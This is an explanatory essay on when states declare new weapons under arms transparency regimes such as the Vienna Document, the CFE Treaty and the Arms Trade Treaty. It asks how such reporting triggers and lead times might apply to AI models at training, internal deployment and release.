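# When States Must Declare a Weapon or an AI Model: Reporting at Entry into Service or During Development

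## The stages at which a weapon or an AI model can be declared

Arms transparency agreements require or invite states to tell one another about the weapons they hold, build, buy and sell. Governments join them to reduce misunderstanding, since a state that knows what weapons to expect from its neighbour has less reason to assume the worst and arm against it. Every such agreement has to settle when a state developing a new tank, missile or AI model must tell the others.

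A state could declare a weapon when a laboratory starts work on it, when a minister approves the programme, when it is first tested, or when a regiment takes delivery. These dates can be years apart. In conventional arms control, states usually report a weapon late, when their forces receive it or when they sell it abroad, and most research and development goes unreported. No arms agreement yet covers AI models in this way. The existing duties come from ordinary legislation and fall on developers. A rule between states for AI would also have to specify when a model must be declared, and the practice for conventional weapons does not apply neatly to AI models.

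A *declaration* is a report that an agreement requires a state to make to other states or to an international body. The *reporting trigger* is the event that creates the duty to declare, such as a decision to build, a first test or a first deployment. *Lead time* is the interval between the declaration and the day the system can be used. It is zero if the state reports on that day and negative if it reports later. *National technical means* are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it uses to check other states' declarations. They affect the choice of trigger because a satellite can photograph a hull on a slipway but not a design on an engineer's computer.

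### The stages of a weapon

A weapon starts as research on an engine, a sensor or a material, with no commitment to a product. The government then decides to develop the weapon and opens a funded programme. Engineers build a prototype and test it, at first on their own ranges and later with military crews in realistic conditions. If the results are good enough, a factory starts production. Entry into service, also called fielding, is the point at which the armed forces receive the system for operational use. The weapon may then serve for decades, during which upgrades can change it considerably and the state may export it.

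The best public figures on how long this takes come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, gives an average of 12 years to get a weapon system to service members. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July 2026, gives a breakdown for the costliest programmes. It measures the time from programme start to "initial operational capability", the point at which some units typically have the system and can operate and maintain it. The 43 major programmes that had reached this point took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had not reached it and were expected to take 149 months.

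The round figure of 12 years is closer to the forecast for unfinished programmes than to the record of finished ones. The forecast is probably optimistic, because another 15 programmes had no date to report or a classified one, and GAO expects the average to rise. The figures also count from the start of the programme, so they exclude earlier research. But they cover the most expensive American systems, and a small drone or a modified truck takes far less time.

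The stages are less orderly in practice than on paper. The Pentagon has a fast track, the "middle tier of acquisition", which it intends programmes to complete in five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, so they were in effect still doing research after the decision to develop. Programmes can also be cancelled or cut back after years of work. The US Army terminated the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, after more than seven years of development. The Navy cut its Constellation class of frigates from 20 ships to two after more than five years. A control system for GPS satellites had taken 13 years and over $7 billion when the Air Force's acquisition executive recommended cancelling it. If the decision to develop had triggered a declaration, the United States would have reported all of these programmes to other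 states, with quantities and dates that turned out to be wrong.

### The stages of an AI model

The earliest stage at which a state could declare an AI model is when a developer allocates computing power to the project. Much of that computing power goes into work that resembles weapons research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the final run as the last step in a long exploration, after developers have run experiments at various scales, generated artificial data and trained models that are never released. Developers can measure this stage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, voluntarily reports how it divides its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

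The main training run produces the model from data. Its size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, that it uses. This stage takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then adapt the model or add abilities through further training, called post-training, which they typically alternate with testing until the results satisfy them.

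*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning, a post-training method that rewards good outputs, as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A declaration made at the end of the main training run would therefore describe the model before it had gained these abilities.

The next stage is internal deployment, when a finished model is used only inside the organisation that made it. Release to outside users or, for a military, fielding comes after that, followed by updates. Internal deployment has no close counterpart for a tank, and it can last for months or longer. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, and that a developer may keep a model in-house for its whole life.

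In a more recent case, Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's system card (the developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks). Anthropic had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems. It published the card six weeks later, on 7 April, when it released the model to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. It did not go on to release that model generally.

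The definition used here counts a model as internally deployed while only its developer has access to it, so a duty to report internal deployment lapses on the day of release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects this definition and proposes that a model counts as internally deployed if its developer uses it for work that shapes the developer's own AI research or infrastructure, whether or not the public can use the same model. The duty would then continue after release for as long as the model helps to build its successors.

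Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that training runs longer than roughly nine months do not make sense, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would do as well or better. If the trend continues, the largest runs will reach that limit around 2027. In a study of chip lifespans, Epoch AI also notes that developers often announce a model publicly "weeks or months" after training ends.

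A major American weapon has needed 132 months, about fifteen times as long as the nine months for an AI model. This overstates the difference somewhat, because GAO counts from the start of a programme, while the nine months exclude the experiments before the run. Even if those experiments took another year, the weapon would still take about six times as long.

### Where the parallel fails

The largest difference is that AI has no production stage. A state that has tested a tank must still build hundreds of them, which takes time and happens in factories that other states can photograph. A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and copying it costs almost nothing. Requiring states to declare weapons at production can therefore give useful warning, but that option does not exist for AI.

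Someone who can copy a model may still be unable to run it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, opened hosted access the same day and released the weights eleven days later. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Moonshot's own guidance recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips on which such models run, so many people who could download the model could not run it. The paper proposes recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when hosted access opens, when the weights become available, and when a given user actually deploys it. A state with large data centres can treat the last three as nearly one date, and such states would be the main concern in an arms agreement.

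It is also hard to say when fielding begins. A missile that leaves the factory still needs crews, spare parts and doctrine before it is a military capability, whereas a model can be in use on the day training ends, and sometimes sooner. As Pistillo points out, Anthropic put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to provisional internal use during late-stage training. A rule that covered only "finished" models would miss those weeks of use, and it would not require a report from a developer that never finished its model.

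A weapon can also be declared when it is exported. The seller of a tank knows who has it, but a developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available to everyone at once and cannot recall them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes of open-weight models generally. The old practice of exporting weaker variants of weapons does have an AI equivalent. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the two successors to Mythos Preview, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, are the same model, except that Fable 5 does not answer prompts about security, biology or chemistry and gives poorer answers about building advanced AI. A declaration that covered only the public version would understate what the developer has.

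### Trigger, deadline and content

A reporting rule must specify which event triggers a report, how long after that event the report is due, and what it must contain. Negotiators tend to argue about the trigger, but a bad deadline or bad content requirements can make a well-chosen trigger ineffective.

The effect of the deadline is simple arithmetic. If the trigger falls on day *T*, the rule allows *d* days to report, and the system becomes usable on day *U*, then a state that uses all the time allowed gives a lead time of

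*L* = *U* − (*T* + *d*).

If a weapon takes 132 months from programme start to enter service, and a state must declare it within 30 days of programme start, other states get about 131 months of notice. The deadline uses up less than 1% of the 132 months, so negotiators have little reason to spend time on it.

Suppose a hypothetical but realistic AI model has a main training run of 120 days and 30 days of post-training, after which staff begin to use it. With the same 30-day deadline, a trigger at the start of the run makes the report due 120 days before staff begin using the model, while a trigger at the end of the main run makes it due the day they begin. If the trigger is public release, and release comes six weeks after internal use begins, as it did with Mythos Preview, the report is due 72 days after staff begin using the model. The clause on when to report, which an arms control lawyer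 might copy from an older treaty without much thought, therefore becomes one of the most important in the text.

The formula also depends on how "usable" is defined in *U*. For a weapon, initial operational capability is a tolerable definition. For a model, the developer's staff, a few partners and the general public may each get access on a different date. With GPT-4, the first and last of these dates were half a year apart. If the concern is that a state will use a model for its own research or cyber operations, the relevant date is the first internal use.

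A declaration can include only what is known when it falls due. A state that has just approved a programme can report its purpose, budget and planned quantity, and perhaps little else. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the Army's XM30 infantry combat vehicle programme was about seven years old before it identified its critical technologies. When a state fields a weapon, it can supply photographs, dimensions and the number fielded.

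The same holds for AI. Before a training run starts, a developer knows the planned FLOP, the site and the expected end date, but not what the model will be able to do. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model compresses text, can forecast a model's strength after the main run. But pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, so an early declaration of abilities would be guesswork. A drafter who wants both early notice and a useful description needs to require two reports, a short one at the start and a fuller one after testing.

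### Where existing regimes place the trigger

Under most conventional arms instruments, states declare weapons late. *Transparency in Arms Procurement* (Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman 2020), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study, reviews the main instruments, and nearly all the reporting it describes concerns arms that a state already holds, has acquired or has transferred. The UN Register of Conventional Arms, for example, collects annual reports on the previous year's exports and imports. A tank delivered in January 2026 appears in a report no earlier than January 2027, so its lead time is about minus twelve months. The Vienna Document, a set of military transparency measures among European, North American and Central Asian states, leaves a little room for earlier disclosure because states may demonstrate a new type of weapon before formally deploying it (OSCE, *Vienna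 Document 2011*).

Regimes for nuclear, chemical and biological technology mostly apply at an earlier stage. The table is ordered roughly from the earliest trigger to the latest, with the two AI laws at the end.

| Regime | Subject | Stage at which a report falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, confidence-building measures | Biological research and facilities | Research |
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear facilities and material | Decision to build; some research |
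| Naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s | Warships | Decision to build or start of construction |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Toxic chemicals and the plants that make them | Production, planned and past |
| New START | Long-range nuclear missiles and bombers | Testing and production |
| Vienna Document | Major land and air weapons | Entry into service |
| Inter-American transparency convention | Major conventional arms | Acquisition; export |
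| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Major conventional arms | Export and import |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Conventional arms | Export and import |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI models | Main training run; release |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Frontier AI models | Internal deployment; release |

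## How reporting at entry into service works: the Vienna Document and the arms registers

The Vienna Document contains some of the most detailed rules that states have agreed for declaring a new conventional weapon. It belongs to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 participating states. Governments adopted the first version in 1990. The German Federal Foreign Office (2025), in *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, counts four updates since then, most recently in 2011. The Document is politically binding, meaning that governments have promised to follow it but no court can enforce it. Most of the text concerns troops, exercises and inspections, and the rules on new weapons fill only a few paragraphs.

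The duties to report deployment plans, supply technical data and hold demonstrations predate the 2011 version and have kept the same paragraph numbers since 1994, although the list of data has moved to an annex. An official applying them starts with a date in December.

### Deployment plans by 15 December

By 15 December each year, every participating state sends all the others a description of its forces, valid from 1 January, and its plans for deploying major weapons in the coming year. The description covers units down to the brigade or regiment, with each unit's location, peacetime strength and number of weapons of each type. Paragraph 14 of the OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999) requires the plans to give the type and name of each weapon, the total number, the number for each unit "whenever possible", and how far the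 deployment will add to existing weapons or replace them. A neighbour will probably look first at the entry on replacement, since 50 tanks that replace 50 old ones change the balance much less than 50 extra tanks.

The Vienna Document gives some warning because states report their deployment plans, but the amount depends on when in the year the weapon enters service. A state that reports on the last permitted day gives 17 days' notice of a weapon that enters service on 1 January and 381 days' notice of one that enters service on 31 December. If deployments are spread evenly over the year, the average is 199 days, or about six and a half months. Even the longest notice is less than a tenth of the 132 months that a major American weapon takes.

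The annual deadline also makes the notice period vary arbitrarily with the fielding date. An army that plans to field a tank on 20 December 2027 must announce it by 15 December 2026, a year ahead, but if it plans to field the tank on 5 January 2028, it can wait until 15 December 2027, three weeks ahead.

A fixed notice period would avoid this, and the Vienna Document has one for troops. If a state plans a large temporary increase in a unit's personnel and could not include it in the December report, it must normally tell the others at least 42 days before the increase takes effect. The paragraphs on deployment plans contain no such duty. If a ministry decides in March to field a new rocket launcher in June, it does not have to correct the plan it sent in December, and other states may learn of the launcher only when the technical data fall due.

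### Data and photographs of a new type

Under paragraph 11.2, a state must supply technical data on a new type or version of a weapon when the weapon first appears in its deployment plans or, at the latest, when it first deploys the weapon in the "zone of application". The zone covers Europe, the adjoining seas and airspace, and the Central Asian states, but not North America or Russia east of the Urals.

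States must supply the data only once. If another state has already supplied data for the same weapon, a later user can certify that those data apply to its own system and give its national name for the weapon. The 1999 version of the Vienna Document also requires states to tell the other participants when a type leaves service.

In the United States, the military command for Europe was once responsible for submitting photographs and technical information on new types deployed into the zone. An instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff has since moved this work to the headquarters of the individual services. This makes sense because the Army knows more about an Army vehicle than a regional command does.

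The declaration is short. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 1994 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1994) has the following fields for a battle tank.

| Field | Entry | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Designation | Every tank |
| National nomenclature | Name | Every tank |
| Main gun | Calibre | Every tank |
| Unladen weight | Weight | Every tank |
| Night vision | Yes or no | New types and versions |
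| Additional armour | Yes or no | New types and versions |
| Track width | Centimetres | New types and versions |
| Floating capability | Yes or no | New types and versions |
| Snorkelling equipment | Yes or no | New types and versions |

The state adds photographs from the side, top and front. A manufacturer's brochure would contain most of this information and much more. The form has no field for the armour's composition, the gun's range, the ammunition, the engine or the aiming system. It makes more sense as an aid to recognition, because an inspector with the photographs can walk through a barracks, tell the new tank from the old one and count both.

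States report even less about other weapons. For a new combat aircraft, they give the type, the name and any built-in armament, so a state can declare a stealth fighter without mentioning its radar, its range or the missiles it carries. For a multiple rocket launcher, they give the calibre and the number of tubes. Neither figure gives the rockets' range, which a neighbour would most like to know and which can change when the crew loads a different missile.

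The Vienna Document has no reporting form for some weapons. Its list covers tanks, other armoured vehicles, vehicle-mounted anti-tank missile launchers, artillery of 100 mm and above, armoured bridge-layers, combat aircraft and helicopters. It omits warships and has no separate entry for drones. *From crisis to strategy* (Graef, 2025) names drones and long-range precision strikes as the new challenges that the war in Ukraine has posed for European arms control.

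The table also omits software. If an army installed an AI system that found and tracked targets for its tanks, none of the nine entries would change. The drafters of the rule would have to decide whether such an upgrade should count as a new type. Miotto, in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states should draw on the Document to develop confidence-building measures for military AI. The annual calendar, the demonstrations and the right to ask questions could probably be adapted with modest changes, but the technical forms could not, because they describe objects that an inspector can recognise by sight.

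### Demonstrations

Paragraph 31 then requires the first state that deploys a new type in the zone to demonstrate it to all the other participating states at the earliest opportunity, and no later than one year after deployment starts. Only one demonstration of each type is compulsory, however many armies buy it later. The state that arranges the demonstration sets the programme, in co-ordination with the host if it takes place in another country, so it has a good deal of control over what visitors see.

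OSCE's *Decision No. 11/10* (2010) created the exception that allows a state to demonstrate a weapon before formally deploying it. The demonstration can take place "during any phase of the deployment process", provided that the weapon is physically available. The exception is a weak precedent for early disclosure because its purpose was administrative. When OSCE reissued the Document, it explained that an earlier date lets a state combine the demonstration with other events and save money. The exception is also optional, and a state can use it only after the deployment process has begun, so it does not cover a prototype whose future the government has yet to decide.

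The US Army demonstrated two weapons under this rule at Grafenwoehr, Germany, on 19 September 2018. It put a HIMARS rocket launcher on static display and fired live ammunition from a Stryker Dragoon, an armoured infantry vehicle. Egnash (2018) reported in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes that representatives of 28 countries attended, including Russia and Afghanistan. Afghanistan is not an OSCE participating state, so at most 27 of the 56 states entitled to an invitation came. The Army combined the event with tours of the training area because the Vienna Document also requires it to host a visit to a military facility once every five years.

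Many of the visitors had never seen HIMARS before, although American forces had used the launcher since the mid-2000s, including in Iraq and Afghanistan. It counted as new at Grafenwoehr because the Army had only recently fielded it to units in Europe. Paragraph 31 sets a one-year limit, but the zone of application rule delayed the demonstration by more than a decade. By then the press had reported on the launcher's performance.

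Even if the weapon was no surprise, the visit may still have been worthwhile because it brought Russian and American officers into contact, which is one purpose of confidence-building measures. The Russian delegation came even though Russia had annexed Crimea four years earlier and part of the American equipment in Europe was there to deter Russia. Its colonel, Aleksey Belov, told Egnash that relations with the US Army were very good when politicians did not interfere.

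### Procurement plans and research budgets

The chapter on defence planning gives other states information earlier but in less detail. Its stated purpose is transparency about each state's intentions "in the medium to long term". A state must send the others a written account of its defence policy, force plans and spending within three months after its military budget is approved. The 1994 version allowed two months. The chapter applies to all of a state's forces, wherever they are, so it also covers American forces in the United States.

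Two of the Vienna Document's provisions cover equipment before it is fielded. States must describe their procurement of major equipment, including purchases that will start "in the forthcoming years, if planned". They report these purchases using the categories of a United Nations form for military expenditure, such as aircraft, missiles and armoured vehicles. A state can therefore learn that a neighbour intends to spend more on armoured vehicles, but not which vehicle it will buy.

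The other provision concerns research and development. States supply budget figures for the coming year and best estimates for the two years after that, again using the categories of the UN form. For the fourth and fifth years, they give a total and figures for operating costs, procurement and construction, and research and development. Other states can therefore see the research budget up to five years ahead, as one figure for all the armed forces' projects.

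That number is hard to interpret. If a state that spends €4 billion a year on military research begins developing a new missile at €200 million a year, the total rises by 5%. Inflation, a pay settlement, repairs to a test range or a dozen small projects could cause the same rise. If the ministry cancels something else in the same year, the total may not change.

Other states can request clarification within two months of receiving the information, and the state concerned must make "every effort" to answer fully and promptly. The participating states also meet once a year to discuss defence planning. A persistent diplomat could learn something through these requests and meetings, especially from a government with a parliament that publishes its own budget papers. But states must supply only the budget information that is "relevant and releasable", and each state decides for itself what is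 releasable.

### What a neighbour learns, and when

Suppose that a European army starts developing a tank in January 2020 and receives the first ones in January 2031, 132 months later, which is the average for a major American programme. For most of the 2020s, spending on the tank is part of the research budget and can't be identified separately. If the government plans to start buying the tank in 2028, its defence planning reports from the preceding years should show a rise in spending on armoured vehicles. The tank's name, the number on order, the nine data fields and the photographs are due on 15 December 2030, a few weeks before the first regiment receives the tank. The government has until January 2032 to demonstrate it.

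The Document does not require the state to name the project before that December. Prototypes go unreported, however many the army builds and wherever it tests them, because the forces report covers weapons in formations and units, and a test vehicle on a proving ground belongs to neither. Cancelled weapons may never be reported. The US Army cancelled the M-10 Booker before it reached a garrison in Europe, so the United States never had to supply data on it.

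The zone creates a larger gap for states with territory outside it. A weapon can enter service in Texas or Siberia and never appear in the exchange of weapon data if it stays there. The rule covers nearly everything the German and Polish armies field at home, because both countries lie entirely within the zone. A worldwide AI agreement would probably need to avoid such a boundary, since a model on a server in one country can serve users in another.

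Reformers have mostly sought changes other than earlier reporting of new weapons. After the 2011 reissue, about eighteen proposals were before the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation, which negotiates the Document. The OSCE's examples included larger inspection quotas, lower thresholds for notifying exercises, notice of large military transits and an exchange of information on navies. All of these would have revealed more about where forces are and what they are doing, without making states report a new weapon earlier.

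### The CFE Treaty and weapons that did not count

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in November 1990, capped the number of weapons each group of states could hold between the Atlantic and the Urals. The limit for battle tanks, for example, was 20,000 per group. The treaty text published by the British foreign ministry, FCDO (1993), lists five categories of weapons: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and combat helicopters.

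Article III of the treaty counts all weapons in these categories within the area towards the cap, with some exceptions. A weapon does not count while it is being manufactured, which includes tests connected with manufacture. It also does not count if the state uses it exclusively for research and development. Other exceptions cover museum pieces and weapons awaiting disposal or export.

These exceptions are reasonable in a treaty about numbers, because a prototype adds almost nothing to an army's strength and a government would resent giving up a tank in a regiment to make room for one on a test track. But as a result, the totals in the most ambitious conventional arms treaty of the period left out weapons that had not yet entered service. States did report each year how many weapons of the types it limited had entered service in the area over the previous twelve months, a retrospective version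 of the Vienna Document's deployment plan.

The exceptions apply only to weapons that a state handles "in a manner consistent with" its normal practices, so other parties have grounds to object if a state that has always kept five tanks for research suddenly claims to have five hundred. The Soviet Union showed why the treaty needed such protection soon after signing it, when it moved equipment from three army divisions to naval command and argued that the limits no longer applied to that equipment. The other parties rejected this, and the dispute held up ratification until Moscow agreed in June 1991 to count the equipment. An exemption for research in an AI agreement would invite similar manoeuvres, because a developer can describe almost any use of an unreleased model as research.

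The treaty also identified weapons differently, by listing them by name. Its *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) lists existing tanks, from the American M-1 and the German Leopard 2 to the Soviet T-80, and sets procedures for supplying technical data and photographs and for updating the lists. A list prevents arguments about whether a given vehicle is a tank, but it goes out of date as soon as somebody fields a new type, so the updating procedure matters more than the original list.

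### Export and import as the trigger

The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms instead collects annual reports on the arms trade. The General Assembly created it in 1991, after the Gulf War had drawn attention to how many weapons Iraq had bought abroad. The reports cover seven categories: tanks, armoured vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Reporting is voluntary. More than 170 states have taken part at least once, but the number reporting each year has fallen since peaking in the early 2000s.

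Purchases from a state's own factories are outside this core, but the UN invites governments to report them as background information, along with the weapons they already hold. If Estonia buys howitzers from South Korea, the transfer belongs in both countries' reports, but the UN only invites South Korea to report identical howitzers that its own army buys from the same factory. The 1991 resolution that set up the Register anticipated including holdings and national production on the same footing as trade, but later groups of government experts never agreed to do so.

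The result favours states with large arms industries. A country that imports all its weapons discloses nearly everything it acquires if it reports faithfully. The United States, Russia, China and France can arm their forces largely from domestic production, which a complete report on trade would omit. These countries are also the most likely to develop new weapons. An AI register built on the same principle would record a model when a foreign customer obtained it, but would miss a model that a government had trained for its own forces.

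Export has one clear advantage as a trigger for reporting, which is that two states take part in it. If the seller reports 40 tanks and the buyer reports 30, anyone can see the discrepancy and ask about it. When a state builds a weapon for itself, it is the only source of information about that weapon unless other states have satellites or spies.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, made much of this practice legally binding. It covers the Register's seven categories plus small arms and light weapons, and more than 110 states have joined. Article 13 requires each party to report the previous calendar year's exports and imports by 31 May, though parties may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. China joined in 2020. Russia has never signed, and the United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it did not intend to become a party.

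The treaty does not apply when a state moves its own weapons abroad for its own use and keeps ownership of them. When the US Army brought HIMARS to its units in Germany, the move was therefore not a transfer under the treaty, although it did trigger the Vienna Document's rules on new types. If the Army had sold the launchers to Germany, the sale would have been a transfer under the treaty.

Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty may report either actual deliveries or the exports they have authorised, and the choice greatly affects lead time. Suppose a government licenses the sale of a fighter aircraft in January 2026 for delivery in 2029. The sale is due in the May 2027 report if the government reports authorisations, at least a year and a half before the aircraft arrives, but not until May 2030 if it reports deliveries. Export is usually a late trigger for reporting, but a rule that required reporting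 once the export was licensed would often give more warning than a Vienna Document deployment plan.

The Inter-American transparency convention closes part of the Register's gap. Its parties must report a weapon within 90 days of adding it to their armed forces' inventory, whether they imported it or built it themselves. This is probably the clearest example of a reporting duty triggered by entry into service, and it shows that states can agree to treat domestically built and imported weapons alike.

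The table applies the lead-time formula to each of these duties. For the registers it counts from the day of delivery.

| Duty | Latest date for the report | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document: deployment plan | 15 December before the year of deployment | 17 to 381 days |
| Vienna Document: data and photographs | First deployment in the zone | 0 days |
| Inter-American convention: acquisition | 90 days after the weapon joins the inventory | −90 days |
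| Vienna Document: demonstration | One year after deployment starts | −365 days |
| UN Register and Arms Trade Treaty: deliveries | 31 May of the following year | −151 to −515 days |

### Who still takes part

Russia no longer takes part in the Vienna Document's exchanges. It suspended inspections in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and the German Federal Foreign Office dates its permanent retreat to March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. On 16 January 2023, Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of the Russian delegation to the Vienna talks, wrote to the chair of the Forum for Security Co-operation that Russia would not supply data on its forces for 2023, according to Mamul.am, an Armenian news site relaying other media. The data had been due a month earlier.

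According to SWP (2025), a German foreign policy institute, Ukraine also stopped reporting after the invasion, declaring that it would no longer comply with its obligations, and other states then stopped sending information to Russia over the OSCE's communications network. In March 2025, Graef found both Russia and Ukraine absent from the annual exchange. Armenia and Azerbaijan apply the Document only to a limited extent because of the conflicts of recent years, according to the German ministry.

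Germany and its NATO allies continue to support the Document, and the ministry points out that states still carry out many measures elsewhere in the OSCE area. These measures keep the procedures in use and the staff trained. But many of the remaining participants are allies who can learn about one another's tanks in other ways. The exchange was most useful between NATO members and Russia, and that part has ended.

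Updates to the Vienna Document have also stalled. It provides for a special meeting to reissue it at least every five years, according to OSCE's *Key documents*, but no such update has been possible since 2016, and the German ministry blames Russia for this. In 2019 Germany and 33 co-sponsors, including every NATO member at the time, proposed a package of changes, which Russia rejected outright.

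The CFE Treaty was legally binding but lasted no longer. Graef reports that Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and formally withdrew in May 2023. NATO members responded by suspending their own participation, and Belarus did the same in May 2024.

The late trigger is not to blame for any of this. Numerous signs pointed to the coming invasion in early 2022, including the Russian troops massing near the border, so Ukraine's neighbours did not need a better rule about new tanks to be warned. An agreement with earlier triggers would have met the same refusal to report, possibly sooner, because it would have demanded more.

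Any successor to the Vienna Document may need to be run outside the OSCE. On 6 December 2026 Yulia Zhdanova, who now leads the Russian delegation in Vienna, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that Moscow doubts whether the OSCE should be involved in a future arms control mechanism (*Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control*, 2026). She was responding to suggestions that the organisation could take on some verification and monitor compliance.

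## Why states report late, and what earlier reporting would change

Negotiators working on a successor to the Vienna Document could choose an earlier trigger, such as the decision to build a weapon or its first test. Whether that would be an improvement depends on the declaration's purpose. A government may want warning of a new threat, a way to check that others respect a limit, or reassurance that a neighbour's programme is no worse than it looks, and one trigger is unlikely to serve all three purposes well.

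### Warning, limits and reassurance

Warning helps only if it comes early enough to act on. Suppose a state needs eight years to develop and field an answer to a new tank. If its neighbour declares the tank when it decides to develop it, 132 months before it enters service, the state can have its answer ready three years before the tank does. If the neighbour declares the tank only when its army receives it, the state has no answer for eight years. The Vienna Document's deployment plans, which give about six and a half months' warning on average, leave time to retrain crews and perhaps move a unit, but not to develop anything. A drafter who wants warning should therefore require states to declare a weapon when they decide to develop it.

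To check a limit, inspectors need to know how many weapons count towards it and where they are. News that a ministry has approved a programme doesn't help them, because there are no weapons to count yet. The best trigger for reporting here is the event at which a weapon starts to count, preferably one that other states can observe. For a battleship, that might be when the keel is laid. Under the CFE Treaty, a tank started to count roughly when it left the manufacturer.

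Whether a declaration reassures neighbours depends on when it comes and whether they believe it. They start guessing when a satellite photographs an unfamiliar vehicle on a test range, and their guesses tend to be pessimistic. A declaration at the first test reaches them at about that time, when the state has something to show them as evidence. Declaring the project years earlier would mostly make them worry about a weapon that did not yet exist.

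Governments can sign the same text for different reasons. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. The main example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. Drafters should therefore not expect the parties to agree on one purpose before agreeing on a reporting trigger, but should know which purpose each proposed trigger would sacrifice.

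### Can other states check an early declaration?

The most serious reason for waiting is that outsiders can't easily observe laboratory work. A state can leave a laboratory out of its declaration, as Iran did with several nuclear sites, and others may not find out for years. American officials gave a similar reason in 1972 for treating field testing as the start of "development" under the ABM Treaty.

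Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a formal model to explain why states so often refuse to let inspectors in. In the model, one state can invest in a new weapon, with some chance of success in each period. A second state watches the first and can respond with war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. The first state decides whether to allow monitoring, which includes inspections, overflights and voluntary reports. Monitoring makes the second state more likely to detect any arming, but it may also reveal things that would help that state in a war, such as the layout of a base. Coe and Vaynman assume that observers sometimes miss arming but never see it where there is none.

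An agreement then requires monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit the information than keep the bargain. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the arming state can safely allow, no agreement is possible. In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

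In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited their battleships by treaty but went on competing in aircraft. The naval treaties needed no inspections because large warships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new battleship. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have watched the factories, but Britain feared that they would also discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

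Weapons research resembles the aircraft more than the battleships. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible bans, one on producing the material for a nuclear bomb and one on turning that material into a bomb. Producing the material takes a few large plants that work slowly. Building the bomb is a small, quick job that a state could do at any of many military bases and pass off as conventional explosives testing, so inspectors would have to visit far more places and would see far more secrets. Much early research is hard to inspect for the same reasons.

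In Iraq in the 1990s, the office responsible for concealing the country's weapons programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents. Inspectors who learned enough to confirm that the programmes had ended would also have learned how to reach Saddam. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections at the most sensitive sites, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

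A better method of checking can sometimes solve the problem. In 1987, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles after American negotiators dropped a demand for inspections anywhere at any time. The Americans instead proposed a sensor at one factory that could detect banned missiles as they left, without revealing the technical details of the missiles that were still allowed.

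The three cases illustrate the theory well but test it only weakly, since they were chosen for the article and other factors also kept those states from reaching agreement. The model also concerns limits on arms. A rule that only requires declarations can probably work with weaker checks, because no state gives up weapons in reliance on what others declare. Some of the checking can also wait until a new missile reaches a regiment, when other states can see whether its owner declared it on time. That would expose a hidden programme only if it succeeded, and then years late.

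### Does an early declaration give away the design?

Defence ministries often object that early disclosure would help rivals copy or defeat a weapon. This objection is mostly to the report's content rather than its timing. A state could declare only that it is developing a tank, with a rough date and quantity, which would reveal less than the Vienna Document's nine data fields do. Holmes (2020) makes the general point in *Article Review 145* that a navy can disclose that it is able to hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret.

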